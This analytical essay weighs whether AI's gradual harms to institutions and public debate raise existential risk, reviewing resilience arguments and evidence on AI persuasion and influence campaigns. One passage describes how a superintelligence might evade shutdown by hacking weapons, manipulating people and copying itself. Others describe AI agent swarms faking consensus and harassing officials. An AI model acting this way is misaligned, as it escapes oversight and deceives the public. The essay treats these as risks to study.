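The following figures are illustrative, not estimates. If a major hazard has a 10% chance of occurring, a hazard that occurs has a 10% chance of becoming a global collapse, and a global collapse has a 5% chance of no recovery, the risk of a collapse without recovery is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. If AI weakens institutions enough to double the chance that a hazard becomes a collapse, the risk doubles to 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.001, or one in 1,000, even though AI has not caused any hazard.

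Whether that matters much depends on the chance of no recovery:

| Chance of no recovery | Risk with normal institutions | Risk with weakened institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 100 |

AI doubles the risk in every row, but it adds 500 times more risk in the bottom row than in the top one. Two people could agree about everything AI does to institutions and still disagree by a factor of 500 about how much it adds to existential risk. Their disagreement would be about what survivors could rebuild, and research on disinformation or unemployment would not settle it.

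Kasirzadeh's fallback position, accumulative catastrophic risk, leaves out the chance that a collapse is permanent. On the same figures, weakened institutions raise the chance of a global collapse, permanent or not, from 1% to 2%. Her fallback keeps AI as the main cause but claims a less severe outcome than the original argument, while the risk-factor claim keeps the existential outcome but gives AI a smaller part in it. The two can be combined into the claim that AI makes recoverable collapses from other causes more likely, which is the easiest version to defend.

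Ord raises a difficulty for any argument that depends on two things going wrong. If two independent disasters each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, the chance of both is one in 10,000. The example above assumed that institutions would certainly weaken. If the chance of that were one in two, the risk would rise to 0.00075, and if it were one in a hundred, the risk would barely rise. The objection is therefore strong against rare combinations of disasters but much weaker against slow, widespread harms, which may be quite likely.

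AI could also change the other terms in the formula. If rivalry over AI doubled the chance of a major hazard as well, the risk in the example would reach 0.002. If AI instead halved the chance of collapse by helping governments respond, the risk would fall to 0.00025. The formula does not show which case is closer to the truth.

### What the weaker claim gains and gives up

The weaker claim needs fewer assumptions. Kasirzadeh's argument allows the trigger to be a modest shock. Modest shocks happen every year, so a trigger is almost certain, and the probability of catastrophe depends almost entirely on the chance that one of these shocks becomes a global collapse. That chance must be very low today, because none of them has done so. AI would have to raise it from almost zero to a substantial level. The weaker claim starts with hazards that are already dangerous enough to cause a collapse,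 and AI only has to make that outcome somewhat more likely. It does not require social strains to reinforce one another, or societies to lose the capacity to correct them.

The drawback of the weaker claim is that AI is no longer the cause of the catastrophe. It becomes one of many things that leave the world less able to cope, along with corruption, poverty and bad schools. Ord suggests that better education might be a "security factor", the opposite of a risk factor. But almost anything that helps or harms a society could qualify as either, and he calls his own idea dangerous for this reason. People might use it to justify work they already wanted to do and neglect narrower tasks that already get less attention.

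The choice between the claims matters most for deciding where to spend money. The risk of collapse stays the same if the chance of a major hazard halves while the chance that it becomes a collapse doubles. A government that accepts only the weaker claim can therefore fund whichever is cheaper, preventing hazards or keeping them from becoming collapses, and prevention may often be cheaper. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen repeat Ord's observation that the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Doubling that budget would be far easier than restoring a nation's trust in its institutions.

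If Kasirzadeh's stronger claim is right, preventing particular hazards achieves much less. A society that a modest shock could destroy will soon face another even if the first is prevented, as Holling concluded about the lake trout, so it would have to rebuild its resilience. Liu, Lauta and Maas recommend working on vulnerabilities alongside hazards, partly because preventing pandemics or nuclear war would achieve little if social strife destroyed civilisation a few decades later. They also warn that attempts to remove one weakness can create another.

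The two claims differ less in what they imply for policy on AI itself. Disinformation, biased decisions and job losses hurt people now, which is reason enough to reduce them, and the existential argument mainly affects how much more to spend. Even the version that allows for recovery could justify a lot of extra spending. In the illustration, weakened institutions add one percentage point to the chance of a global collapse. If such a collapse killed only a tenth of humanity, the added risk would mean an expected eight million deaths, not counting future generations.

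## The argument that societies would absorb and correct the damage

Someone can accept that AI worsens social strains, and that the strains feed one another, but still doubt that the damage would build up for decades. When people notice that something is hurting them, they sue, vote, strike, change supplier or demand a new law, and places that escaped the harm help to make up for it. This reply targets the third step of Kasirzadeh's argument, that societies lose the capacity to correct the strains. If they keep that capacity, the world will not become weak enough for a modest shock to bring it down.

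### Four reasons to expect recovery

One reason is that the world has nearly 200 states and many firms, news organisations and supply routes, and many of them can stand in for one another. When the *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal, some ships sailed round Africa instead, which took longer and cost more but still got the goods delivered. To cause a worldwide collapse, AI would have to disable the substitutes as well as the things they replace.

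Substitutes help only if the same shock doesn't disable them too, so the reply also relies on diversity. In the 2000s, computer worms written for Microsoft Windows spread around the world but could not run on other operating systems. Differences between countries can limit damage in a similar way. Propaganda that works in one language and political culture may not persuade people in another, and an attack on voting machines would do little harm to a country that counts paper ballots by hand.

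Redundancy and diversity limit damage, and self-correction repairs it. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Courts, elections, protest and competition also correct mistakes. They can work even if nobody foresaw the harm, as long as people notice it and are able to respond.

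Finally, organisations take up new technology slowly, which leaves time to respond. Slow and uneven uptake also strengthens the other three reasons. If some countries adopt a tool years before others, the later adopters can learn from the earlier ones' mistakes and still have their old methods if the tool fails. A permanent worldwide collapse would require harm to build up faster than societies could correct it, almost everywhere at about the same time.

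### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for slow uptake in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, meaning that it may transform societies, but over decades and with people in control. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the changes people and organisations make to how they work. Each stage can only go so fast, so a leap in what AI can do would not immediately change society.

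Electricity is their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained much from them only after they redesigned whole buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

AI is adopted even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. The American health software company Epic sold a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on the doctor's diagnosis. Failures like this give hospitals and regulators good reason to be careful.

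Narayanan and Kapoor also cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but spent only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours on it. Those figures are two years old, so they are weak evidence about use in late 2026. The precedents are stronger evidence, although a handful of past technologies cannot establish how fast the next one will spread.

Their evidence of self-correction comes from industries where competition once made firms careless. American steamboat operators, meatpackers and mine owners cut corners on safety because other people suffered the consequences. Regulation made the firms bear those consequences themselves, and they stopped competing at the expense of safety. Self-driving cars followed a similar course much faster. Waymo, which deployed its cars cautiously, leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had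 to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture.

They acknowledge that social media is the exception. They treat the algorithms that choose what people see as a kind of AI. Competition pushed companies towards feeds that relied more heavily on these algorithms, market pressure did not bring profit into line with the public good, and regulators were slow to act. They give two reasons why social media differs from transport. When a car crashes, people can usually tell whether the car was at fault, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still disagree about what harm the feeds do. Transport has also had over a century to develop safety standards.

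This exception is important to Kasirzadeh's argument because most of the harms in her scenario resemble those of social media. Nobody can point to the moment when a country lost trust in its courts, or to the product that caused it. The record of successful correction is therefore strongest for sudden, visible harms, while she is mainly concerned with slow, diffuse ones. Time helps people respond only if they know something is wrong. The banks in Vredenburgh's example had decades to respond, but nobody noticed that their reserves were too low.

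### Resilience as a forecast and as a policy

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring inequality, job losses in some occupations, mass surveillance, a weaker press and less social trust. They say AI amplifies instabilities that societies already have, which is almost exactly the first step of the accumulation argument. But they judge that such accumulated harms, though extremely serious, are "unlikely to be existential". They give little argument for this beyond the general comparison with earlier technologies.

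They do argue at length that governments should build resilience. The risks of a new technology are hard to work out before people use it, so they want governments to prepare to limit whatever damage occurs. Some of their proposals should help however AI develops, such as protecting the free press, funding research on risks, building early warning systems and shielding whistleblowers. More contentiously, they favour releasing powerful models openly and having several regulators instead of one, and they oppose most attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. One reason is that if thousands of applications depend on the same model, a flaw in it exposes all of them. They admit that open release could also make a superintelligence harder to control.

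These proposals are sensible, but they don't support the forecast that societies will recover. If societies absorbed this sort of damage reliably, the press and the labour market would need no special protection. If governments have to carry out a programme to build resilience, they might fail to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor came close to accepting this in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified exceptional restrictions on companies. They concede that attackers need not go through the slow process by which organisations adopt a technology. Their case on deliberate misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on how well societies prepare.

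Narayanan and Kapoor take some hope from the early internet. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites and search engines, and for a time nobody could stop such attacks. Security then improved through better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a similar transition with AI would put schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies in real danger. An attack on power grids is also the trigger in Kasirzadeh's scenario. Slow uptake of AI could give a society more time before its institutions weaken, but it would not delay the attack.

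They call the American government's work on resilience so far "underwhelming", and blame procedures and opportunities to block decisions that have accumulated over decades. Resilience requires legislatures, agencies, hospitals and firms to act together, whereas the president alone could restrict a few AI companies. The resilience reply relies on governments to correct harm, so their slowness is a problem for it even before AI has made anything worse. The original essay also leaves out military AI, so it has no reply to the part of Kasirzadeh's scenario where regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

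### How people push back

Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a more sociological objection. He thinks Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* treat technology as the force that drives history and people as onlookers. In his view, people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and change the course of the technology. He describes several social processes that could make a slow decline speed up, reverse or branch.

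The most basic corrective mechanism is interpretation. People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right, so depositors who fear that a sound bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. A warning about AI can instead prevent the outcome it predicts, because people act to avoid it. Jedlička notes that the political effect of layoffs depends on whom the public blames, even if the real cause was a bad business decision. Interpretation can therefore trigger a correction, but it can also direct the correction at the wrong target. It also depends on public information, which Kasirzadeh expects AI to pollute.

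People who reach the same interpretation may then organise. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly to win rules on the use of AI. Jedlička thinks resistance could grow because AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better placed to organise than the Luddites were. He also expects people whose incomes depend on AI to countermobilise, setting "AI-loyalists" against "anti-AI radicals". The historical cases are good evidence that people resist harmful change but weaker evidence that resistance repairs the harm, since, as Jedlička says, the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

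Past choices also constrain later ones. Economists call this path dependence, or lock-in when a choice becomes very hard to reverse. Britain settled its "gauge war" between rival railway widths with an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges in use before the Civil War, and the Union's victory hastened the spread of a single standard. Early decisions about whether AI models are open or closed, and which rules they follow, could similarly influence the technology for decades. Jedlička uses this to show that there is no single inevitable path. But lock-in can preserve a harmful arrangement as easily as a good one. It could also explain why the damage would last, which Kasirzadeh's account leaves open, so on this point Jedlička may have strengthened the argument he criticises.

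Jedlička makes a stronger case when he discusses differences between political systems. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, which may help it absorb job losses. China's government tightly controls the economy and what people hear about AI. The United States has relied more on voluntary standards. These differences make a uniform worldwide decline less likely and are the best support in his paper for the diversity part of the resilience reply. But state control of information may keep a country calm while making it harder to find out what is going wrong. Jedlička also expects rivalry between these systems to lead to confrontation, which would make a major war more likely.

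The last group of processes is psychological. People can form strong attachments to machines. Jedlička describes a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which children at home bonded within days with robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. People also show reactance, an urge to recover a freedom they feel someone is taking from them. Attachment would lead some people to defend AI, and reactance would lead others to fight it. The theory predicts both responses but not which would be stronger, so it cannot show whether the overall effect would be to correct harm.

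Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity", the point at which people's reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen long before such AI exists, and could even prevent it from being built.

### What Jedlička concedes

Jedlička's paper often makes a better case against smooth scenarios than for recovery, as he acknowledges. Societies have often escaped technological traps by correcting themselves, but he warns that inferring future safety from this record would be survivorship bias. It would mean judging only by the survivors, since a civilisation that failed to correct itself would not be around to discuss the question.

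Even a long record of recovery may not rule out an alarming risk of collapse. Suppose a world has come through 100 similar, independent shocks without a permanent collapse. If each shock had a 3% chance of causing one, the chance of surviving all 100 would be 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 5%. This record therefore casts serious doubt on a risk of 3% per shock, but not on a risk of 1%, since a world facing that risk would survive all 100 more than a third of the time. A 1% risk from every shock would still be alarming. The calculation also assumes that the next shock resembles the earlier ones, which is the point in dispute.

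Jedlička also accepts that the correction may be violent. He links the printing press to the Reformation and, plausibly, to the long series of religious wars that followed, including the Thirty Years' War. Europe reached a new balance, but only after enormous suffering. With today's weapons, a violent correction could itself become the catastrophe. An uprising could fail, and he notes that its suppression might strengthen the existing order for decades.

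Jedlička's final concession brings him close to Kasirzadeh. He can imagine events following the gradual scenarios for a long time before social unrest or revolution breaks out without warning. Kasirzadeh also expects a long decline and then a sudden break, but she thinks the break could be an existential catastrophe, while Jedlička thinks it could change AI's course in almost any direction.

### Does Kasirzadeh leave out correction?

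Jedlička objects that the feedback in both scenarios is "exclusively" self-reinforcing. As stated, this is wrong about Kasirzadeh's scenario, because her zigzag path includes partial recoveries. She writes that a system becomes less able to correct itself as harms accumulate, so each new disruption is more likely to add to the instability than to resolve it. She also asks for early warnings that self-correcting feedback is about to fail. All of this presupposes that societies start with some capacity to correct themselves.

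A narrower version of the charge, that Kasirzadeh describes no correction that works, holds up well. Resistance to surveillance only brings more of it, companies block the taxes that would fund a universal basic income, and the protests after the blackout add to the chaos. Each of these could happen, but governments sometimes back down when citizens resist, and companies sometimes lose fights over tax. Kasirzadeh does not explain why attempts at correction would fail so consistently.

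So both sides accept that corrections exist but disagree about how strong they are. Jedlička shows more corrections than her scenario includes, but he does not estimate their strength or ask whether AI would weaken them. He acknowledges that future research needs to specify the conditions under which each process becomes decisive.

### Opportunities to stop

A related argument holds that humanity would have many chances to intervene before AI could destroy it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument from articles and interviews and calls it the checkpoints for intervention argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten everyone, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it runs on, automate the whole economy, let it near weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off, and they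 could choose differently at each checkpoint. The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a version of this argument, saying that the simple way to deal with a doomsday computer is not to build one.

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligence could hack into weapons systems without being granted access, make money on financial markets, manipulate people and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. The decision whether to build one is a more promising checkpoint, but it works only if people recognise the danger and cooperate to avoid it. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both conditions, because AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Political mobilisation over AI has grown since then, so the letter's failure is limited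 evidence about what would happen now.

The argument concerns superintelligence, but a similar argument about accumulated harm would be stronger in one respect. A firm can stop using a biased hiring tool, or a court can order it to stop, and the tool will not copy itself to another country to avoid being shut down. The later checkpoints that fail against a superintelligence may therefore work against ordinary software.

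Checkpoints are hard to recognise. Building a superintelligence would be a momentous decision, while slow accumulation consists of thousands of routine purchases, like those of the hospitals in Vredenburgh's example. Swoboda and colleagues make a similar point about another argument, observing that researchers who work separately and sensibly could together create a serious risk. Checkpoints also become less useful over time. After a year, a tax office could switch off its AI system with some inconvenience, but after fifteen years it might have nobody left who could process the returns by hand.

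### Whether the means of recovery survive

Most of the evidence for the resilience reply comes from harms such as recessions, pandemics and reckless industries, which were severe but mostly left societies' means of correction intact. Kasirzadeh is concerned with harms that damage those means. A healthy adult who has recovered from every cold and flu has good reason to expect to recover from the next one, but that record is little comfort after an infection with HIV, which attacks the immune system itself.

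Whether a society can absorb steady damage can depend on whether that damage also weakens its capacity for repair. Suppose AI does 12 units of damage to a society's institutions every year, and the society repairs a fifth of the outstanding damage each year. The total levels off near 60 units, where a year's repairs equal a year's new damage. Now suppose the damage also reduces the capacity for repair, so that the share repaired falls by one percentage point for every ten units outstanding. The most the society can repair in a year is then 10 units, when 100 are outstanding. That is less than the 12 units of new damage, so the total keeps growing.

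| Years of damage | Outstanding if repair stays intact | Outstanding if damage weakens repair |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 43 |
| 10 | 54 | 64 |
| 20 | 59 | 90 |

The numbers are invented, and no one has a unit for institutional damage. But the two societies would look almost the same for the first five years, and both would be repairing more damage every year. The resilience side mostly offers examples of successful correction. Such examples would turn up in both societies, so they could not distinguish the two.

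Better evidence for the reply would therefore show that societies can still correct damage as AI use grows. Journalists and researchers would still be able to find out what AI systems are doing to people, and the public would believe them. Courts and regulators would deal with AI-related complaints as quickly as they did five years earlier. Organisations would still have staff and suppliers who could take over if a system failed. If these conditions held, the resilience reply would be much stronger than it is now. They would not have to hold everywhere, because a few large regions that could still repair themselves and help others would be enough to keep a worldwide collapse from becoming permanent.

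## Whether AI disinformation weakens societies: the evidence

Disinformation matters more to the accumulation argument than most strains do, because it could also weaken a society's ability to repair itself. People who expect AI to have this effect make three claims: that AI can change individual minds, that it can flood public debate with falsehood, and that the spread of fakes makes people distrust true evidence. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a fake video that persuades nobody can still make viewers distrust real videos, and a very persuasive chatbot does little harm if nobody talks to it.

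### Persuasion in the laboratory

The evidence is best on persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, that compared how well AI systems and people persuade. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, and the researchers did not tell participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The persuasive effect is how much further opinions moved than in the control group.

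The researchers gave the human side several advantages. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The professional canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead (points) |
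|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterward they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

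AI won mainly by writing more. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were also poor at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of that partner's claims that were false.

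In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average gift 21 pence above the control group's, and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with the participants, typically ten months after the conversations about policy. AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and humans' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Still, about two points is a large effect to remain from a single 15-minute conversation.

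In an earlier and much larger study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked to 19 AI models about 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people 41% more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, the effect of the conversation had shrunk to between 36% and 42% of its original size.

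The 2025 study casts doubt on the power of propaganda tailored to each person, which plays a large part in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario. Giving the AI details of a participant's opinions and background added less than half a point on average. A system that had read years of someone's private messages might do better, but nobody tested that.

More worryingly, the researchers found that the most effective instruction, to fill the conversation with facts and evidence, made the most persuasive models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under that instruction and 78% of the time otherwise. The false claims seem to have been a by-product of the volume of claims, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive. That test was weak, however, because the instruction to invent raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The researchers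 also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by training a second model to pick its best replies. Safeguards on the leading companies' chatbots would therefore not stop a determined propagandist.

A chatbot that can win a typed argument with a stranger won't necessarily persuade people better than normal campaign methods do. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants talked to a chatbot and others watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot had no consistent advantage. A current model might do better than the one tested, which dates from early 2025, but the advertisement took far less of the viewer's time.

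### From a conversation to an electorate

If a campaign reaches 10% of voters with AI-written messages and moves each by 3 points, average opinion moves by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 points. Three points is a fair guess for a short message. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) reviews trials in which messages by GPT-3, an early language model, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by about 2% to 4%. A conversation moves people further but reaches fewer. If 1% of voters argued with a chatbot for 15 minutes and it moved them by 13 points, average opinion would move by 0.13 points.

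The effect then fades. If 40% of the 0.3 points survived a month, as in the 2025 study, 0.12 would be left. A campaign repeated every month would have a larger effect, but if 40% of the accumulated effect survived each month, the total would level off at 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.5 points. The ceiling could be higher, because the fading seems to slow after the first month, or lower, because opponents can use the same tools to counter the campaign.

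A half-point shift can decide a close election, but it would do little damage to a country's ability to hold the next one. The accumulation argument depends on AI changing something deeper than policy preferences, such as people's willingness to accept an election result or believe a court, and the experiments did not measure this.

Disinformation is usually limited most by its reach. One school of thought holds that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People have only so many hours to read and watch, they mostly choose what interests them, and there was already more propaganda than anyone could read before AI made it cheaper to produce. Hackenburg and colleagues accept much of this, noting that messages differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) cites Russia's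 Internet Research Agency campaign on Twitter in 2016, when just 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content and researchers could detect no effect on opinions or turnout.

The argument from attention is strong for outsiders who have to find an audience, but weaker for a company whose chatbot people already consult. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to a chatbot every week. If such a company slanted its chatbot's answers, or a government forced it to, the reach in the calculation could be much higher than 10%. So far, though, few people consult chatbots about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of American adults had used one for information about that year's vote.

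### Elections from 2024 to 2026

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) presents a method for spotting coordinated bursts of AI-written messages. It found rising amounts of both AI content and coordination in data from the 2024 American presidential campaign. The method measures how much people posted, so it doesn't show how many voters changed their minds.

The November 2026 midterm elections were a larger test. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections* cites Wesleyan Media Project figures showing that spending on AI-generated political advertisements had risen from about $50,000 in 2024 to over $187 million. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists interviewed for KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) thought the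 advertisements had made little difference, and one Republican strategist could not remember any of them.

This is weak evidence about persuasion. The Democrats won a landslide that many polls had predicted, and nobody knows how the same Republicans would have done without the advertisements. The result can rule out an effect large enough to reverse a landslide, but not one of a point or two. Many of the advertisements also made no serious attempt to deceive, such as one that showed leading left-wing politicians in Greek armour inside a Trojan horse. A Republican strategist expects voters to be unable to tell AI advertisements from real footage by 2028. If that happens, this election may be a poor guide to the effect of later advertisements.

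Covert foreign campaigns struggled to find an audience. Three groups of accounts linked to China drew most of their attention from their own circles, according to the network analysis firm Graphika. A Russian operation posted AI-made videos on X, but researchers concluded that bots had inflated the view counts. One video, which falsely accused a senator of taking $72 million in suspicious donations, had 155,300 views, two likes and no reposts, UA.News reported in *Researchers uncover inflated views of fakes about US Democrats*.

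OpenAI concluded that stories planted in established media reached more people than fake accounts did, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two operations the company had shut down. An Iranian operation had placed almost 100 articles by seven invented journalists in news outlets. A Russian one had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked some schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. A Polish news report on one event led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on people who profess support for Bandera.

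The Peruvian hoax reached a politician on another continent, but AI contributed little to it. The Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write progress reports for their superiors, and sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused. The hoax spread because people trust schools and newspapers, and because of an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. A propagandist without AI could have done the same, though writing a hundred plausible articles would have taken longer. The main defence is for editors to check who the author is, but small outlets have few editors.

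This record has gaps, because OpenAI can see only what its own users do, and some interference may come to light later or never. But specialists who have weighed the evidence mostly agree about it. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, holds that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, and treats their effect on public opinion as an open question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by a large panel of experts, found growing evidence that AI can produce manipulative content but limited evidence that such content works outside experiments. It also cited theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the cost of distribution and the difficulty of persuasion will limit the damage. The report came out in February, and the midterms gave the panel no reason to revise these findings.

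### Crowds that do not exist

Schroeder and colleagues, including Bostrom, think that past campaigns are a poor guide to future ones because people had to run them. Their paper in *Science* describes "malicious AI swarms", which are groups of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared aim, adapt to how people respond, and need little human supervision. Older bot networks were easy to detect because they posted near-identical messages. Swarm members would each have their own slang and posting habits, and could spend months as ordinary members of an online community before trying to influence it.

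Swarms would mislead people mainly by creating a false consensus. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, but a crowd's judgement is good only when its members think independently. If 100 people each guess a quantity and are typically wrong by 10 units in either direction, their errors mostly cancel and the average is wrong by about 1. If half of them repeat a single source that is just as unreliable, the average is wrong by about 5. A swarm's operator would be that single source, and readers would mistake its 50 accounts for 50 independent judgements.

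Schroeder and colleagues add that swarms could harass journalists and officials until they withdraw from public life, and could spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until voters accept a postponed election. Those harms would damage a society's ability to correct itself, so they would support Kasirzadeh's argument more than any shift in policy opinions would. Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as conditional and name forces that could counter them, including public scepticism and a return to accountable news outlets. Social media companies also have a reason to act, since users who find themselves talking to machines may leave, but the companies may reduce the problem only enough to keep people engaged.

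Nobody has yet shown that such swarms are in wide use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the threat in Africa, concludes that the components exist, such as memory, planning and consistent personas. It distinguishes swarms from sets of fake personas that people still direct, which are a less novel threat. Swarms might avoid the two main weaknesses of ordinary propaganda. An agent embedded in a community of a few hundred people doesn't need mass reach, and daily contact could renew an effect that would otherwise fade. Both advantages remain conjecture until someone observes them in a real swarm or tests one in a controlled setting.

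### AI that corrects false beliefs

AI's ability to persuade makes it good at both spreading falsehoods and correcting them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief weakened, and the reduction lasted through a two-month follow-up. In 2026 Costello and other colleagues showed that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. AI therefore has no built-in tendency towards truth, and its effect on beliefs depends heavily on what the chatbots people use are set up to do.

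Popular chatbots currently give mostly accurate information about elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed 2026) reports that researchers at the Brennan Center, an American policy institute, tested well-known chatbots between February and August 2026 and found that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most chatbot answers about when, where and how to vote were right 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish, according to Bode and Groome. If each of the 8% of adults who consulted a chatbot had asked one such question, about half of one percent of adults would have received a wrong answer. This harms people who miss their chance to vote as a result, but the harm is small compared with that from ordinary confusion about voting rules.

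Labelling a message as AI-generated does not seem to make it less persuasive, according to evidence that Hackenburg and colleagues cite. But *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments suggesting that even a brief lesson makes people harder for AI to persuade. The resilience side can point to such findings as signs that societies are already correcting themselves. However, a conspiracy theorist has to choose to talk to a chatbot that disagrees with him, so correction, like propaganda, is limited by how much attention people give it.

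### Distrust of what is true

Resistance to persuasion does harm if people apply it to everything. If 100 videos of officials taking bribes are in circulation and one is fake, a viewer who believes them all is right 99 times. If someone then adds 98 more fakes, a viewer who can't tell them apart should give each video an even chance of being real, and the 99 officials who were really filmed can plausibly claim that their videos are fake. This happens even if no fake persuades anybody. Exposing the fakes may make the problem worse, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists would welcome being caught for that reason.

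Saifuddin Ahmed, who studies communication at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, considers this the greater danger. He told CNA that fakes allow people to dismiss real evidence as made up, and that election results cannot capture a slow loss of trust in institutions. He is right about election results, so a calm election is little evidence against his claim, but that doesn't show the claim is true. In a survey reported by KPBS, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the midterms, including 58% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans. People can worry about fakes and still believe their newspaper, so the survey measures anxiety better than distrust.

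Still, there are reasons to take the mechanism seriously. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments could hardly tell true claims from false ones, so if they had become more sceptical, they might have rejected both. Chatbots are also poor tools for detecting fakes. Most of those the Brennan Center tested could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves.

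How much harm this does depends on what people stop believing. A reader who ignores anonymous videos and relies more on a newspaper with a good record has adapted well, and Schroeder and colleagues see some sign of such a shift. Kasirzadeh's argument holds only if the same reader stops believing the newspaper too. Researchers can test the short-term effect by showing fakes to half the participants in an experiment and asking all of them to judge genuine reports. Finding out whether the effect builds up across a country would take surveys over many years. The results will be hard to interpret because trust in the media, science and government had fallen sharply in many countries before generative AI arrived, so researchers would have to separate AI's effect from those of earlier causes.

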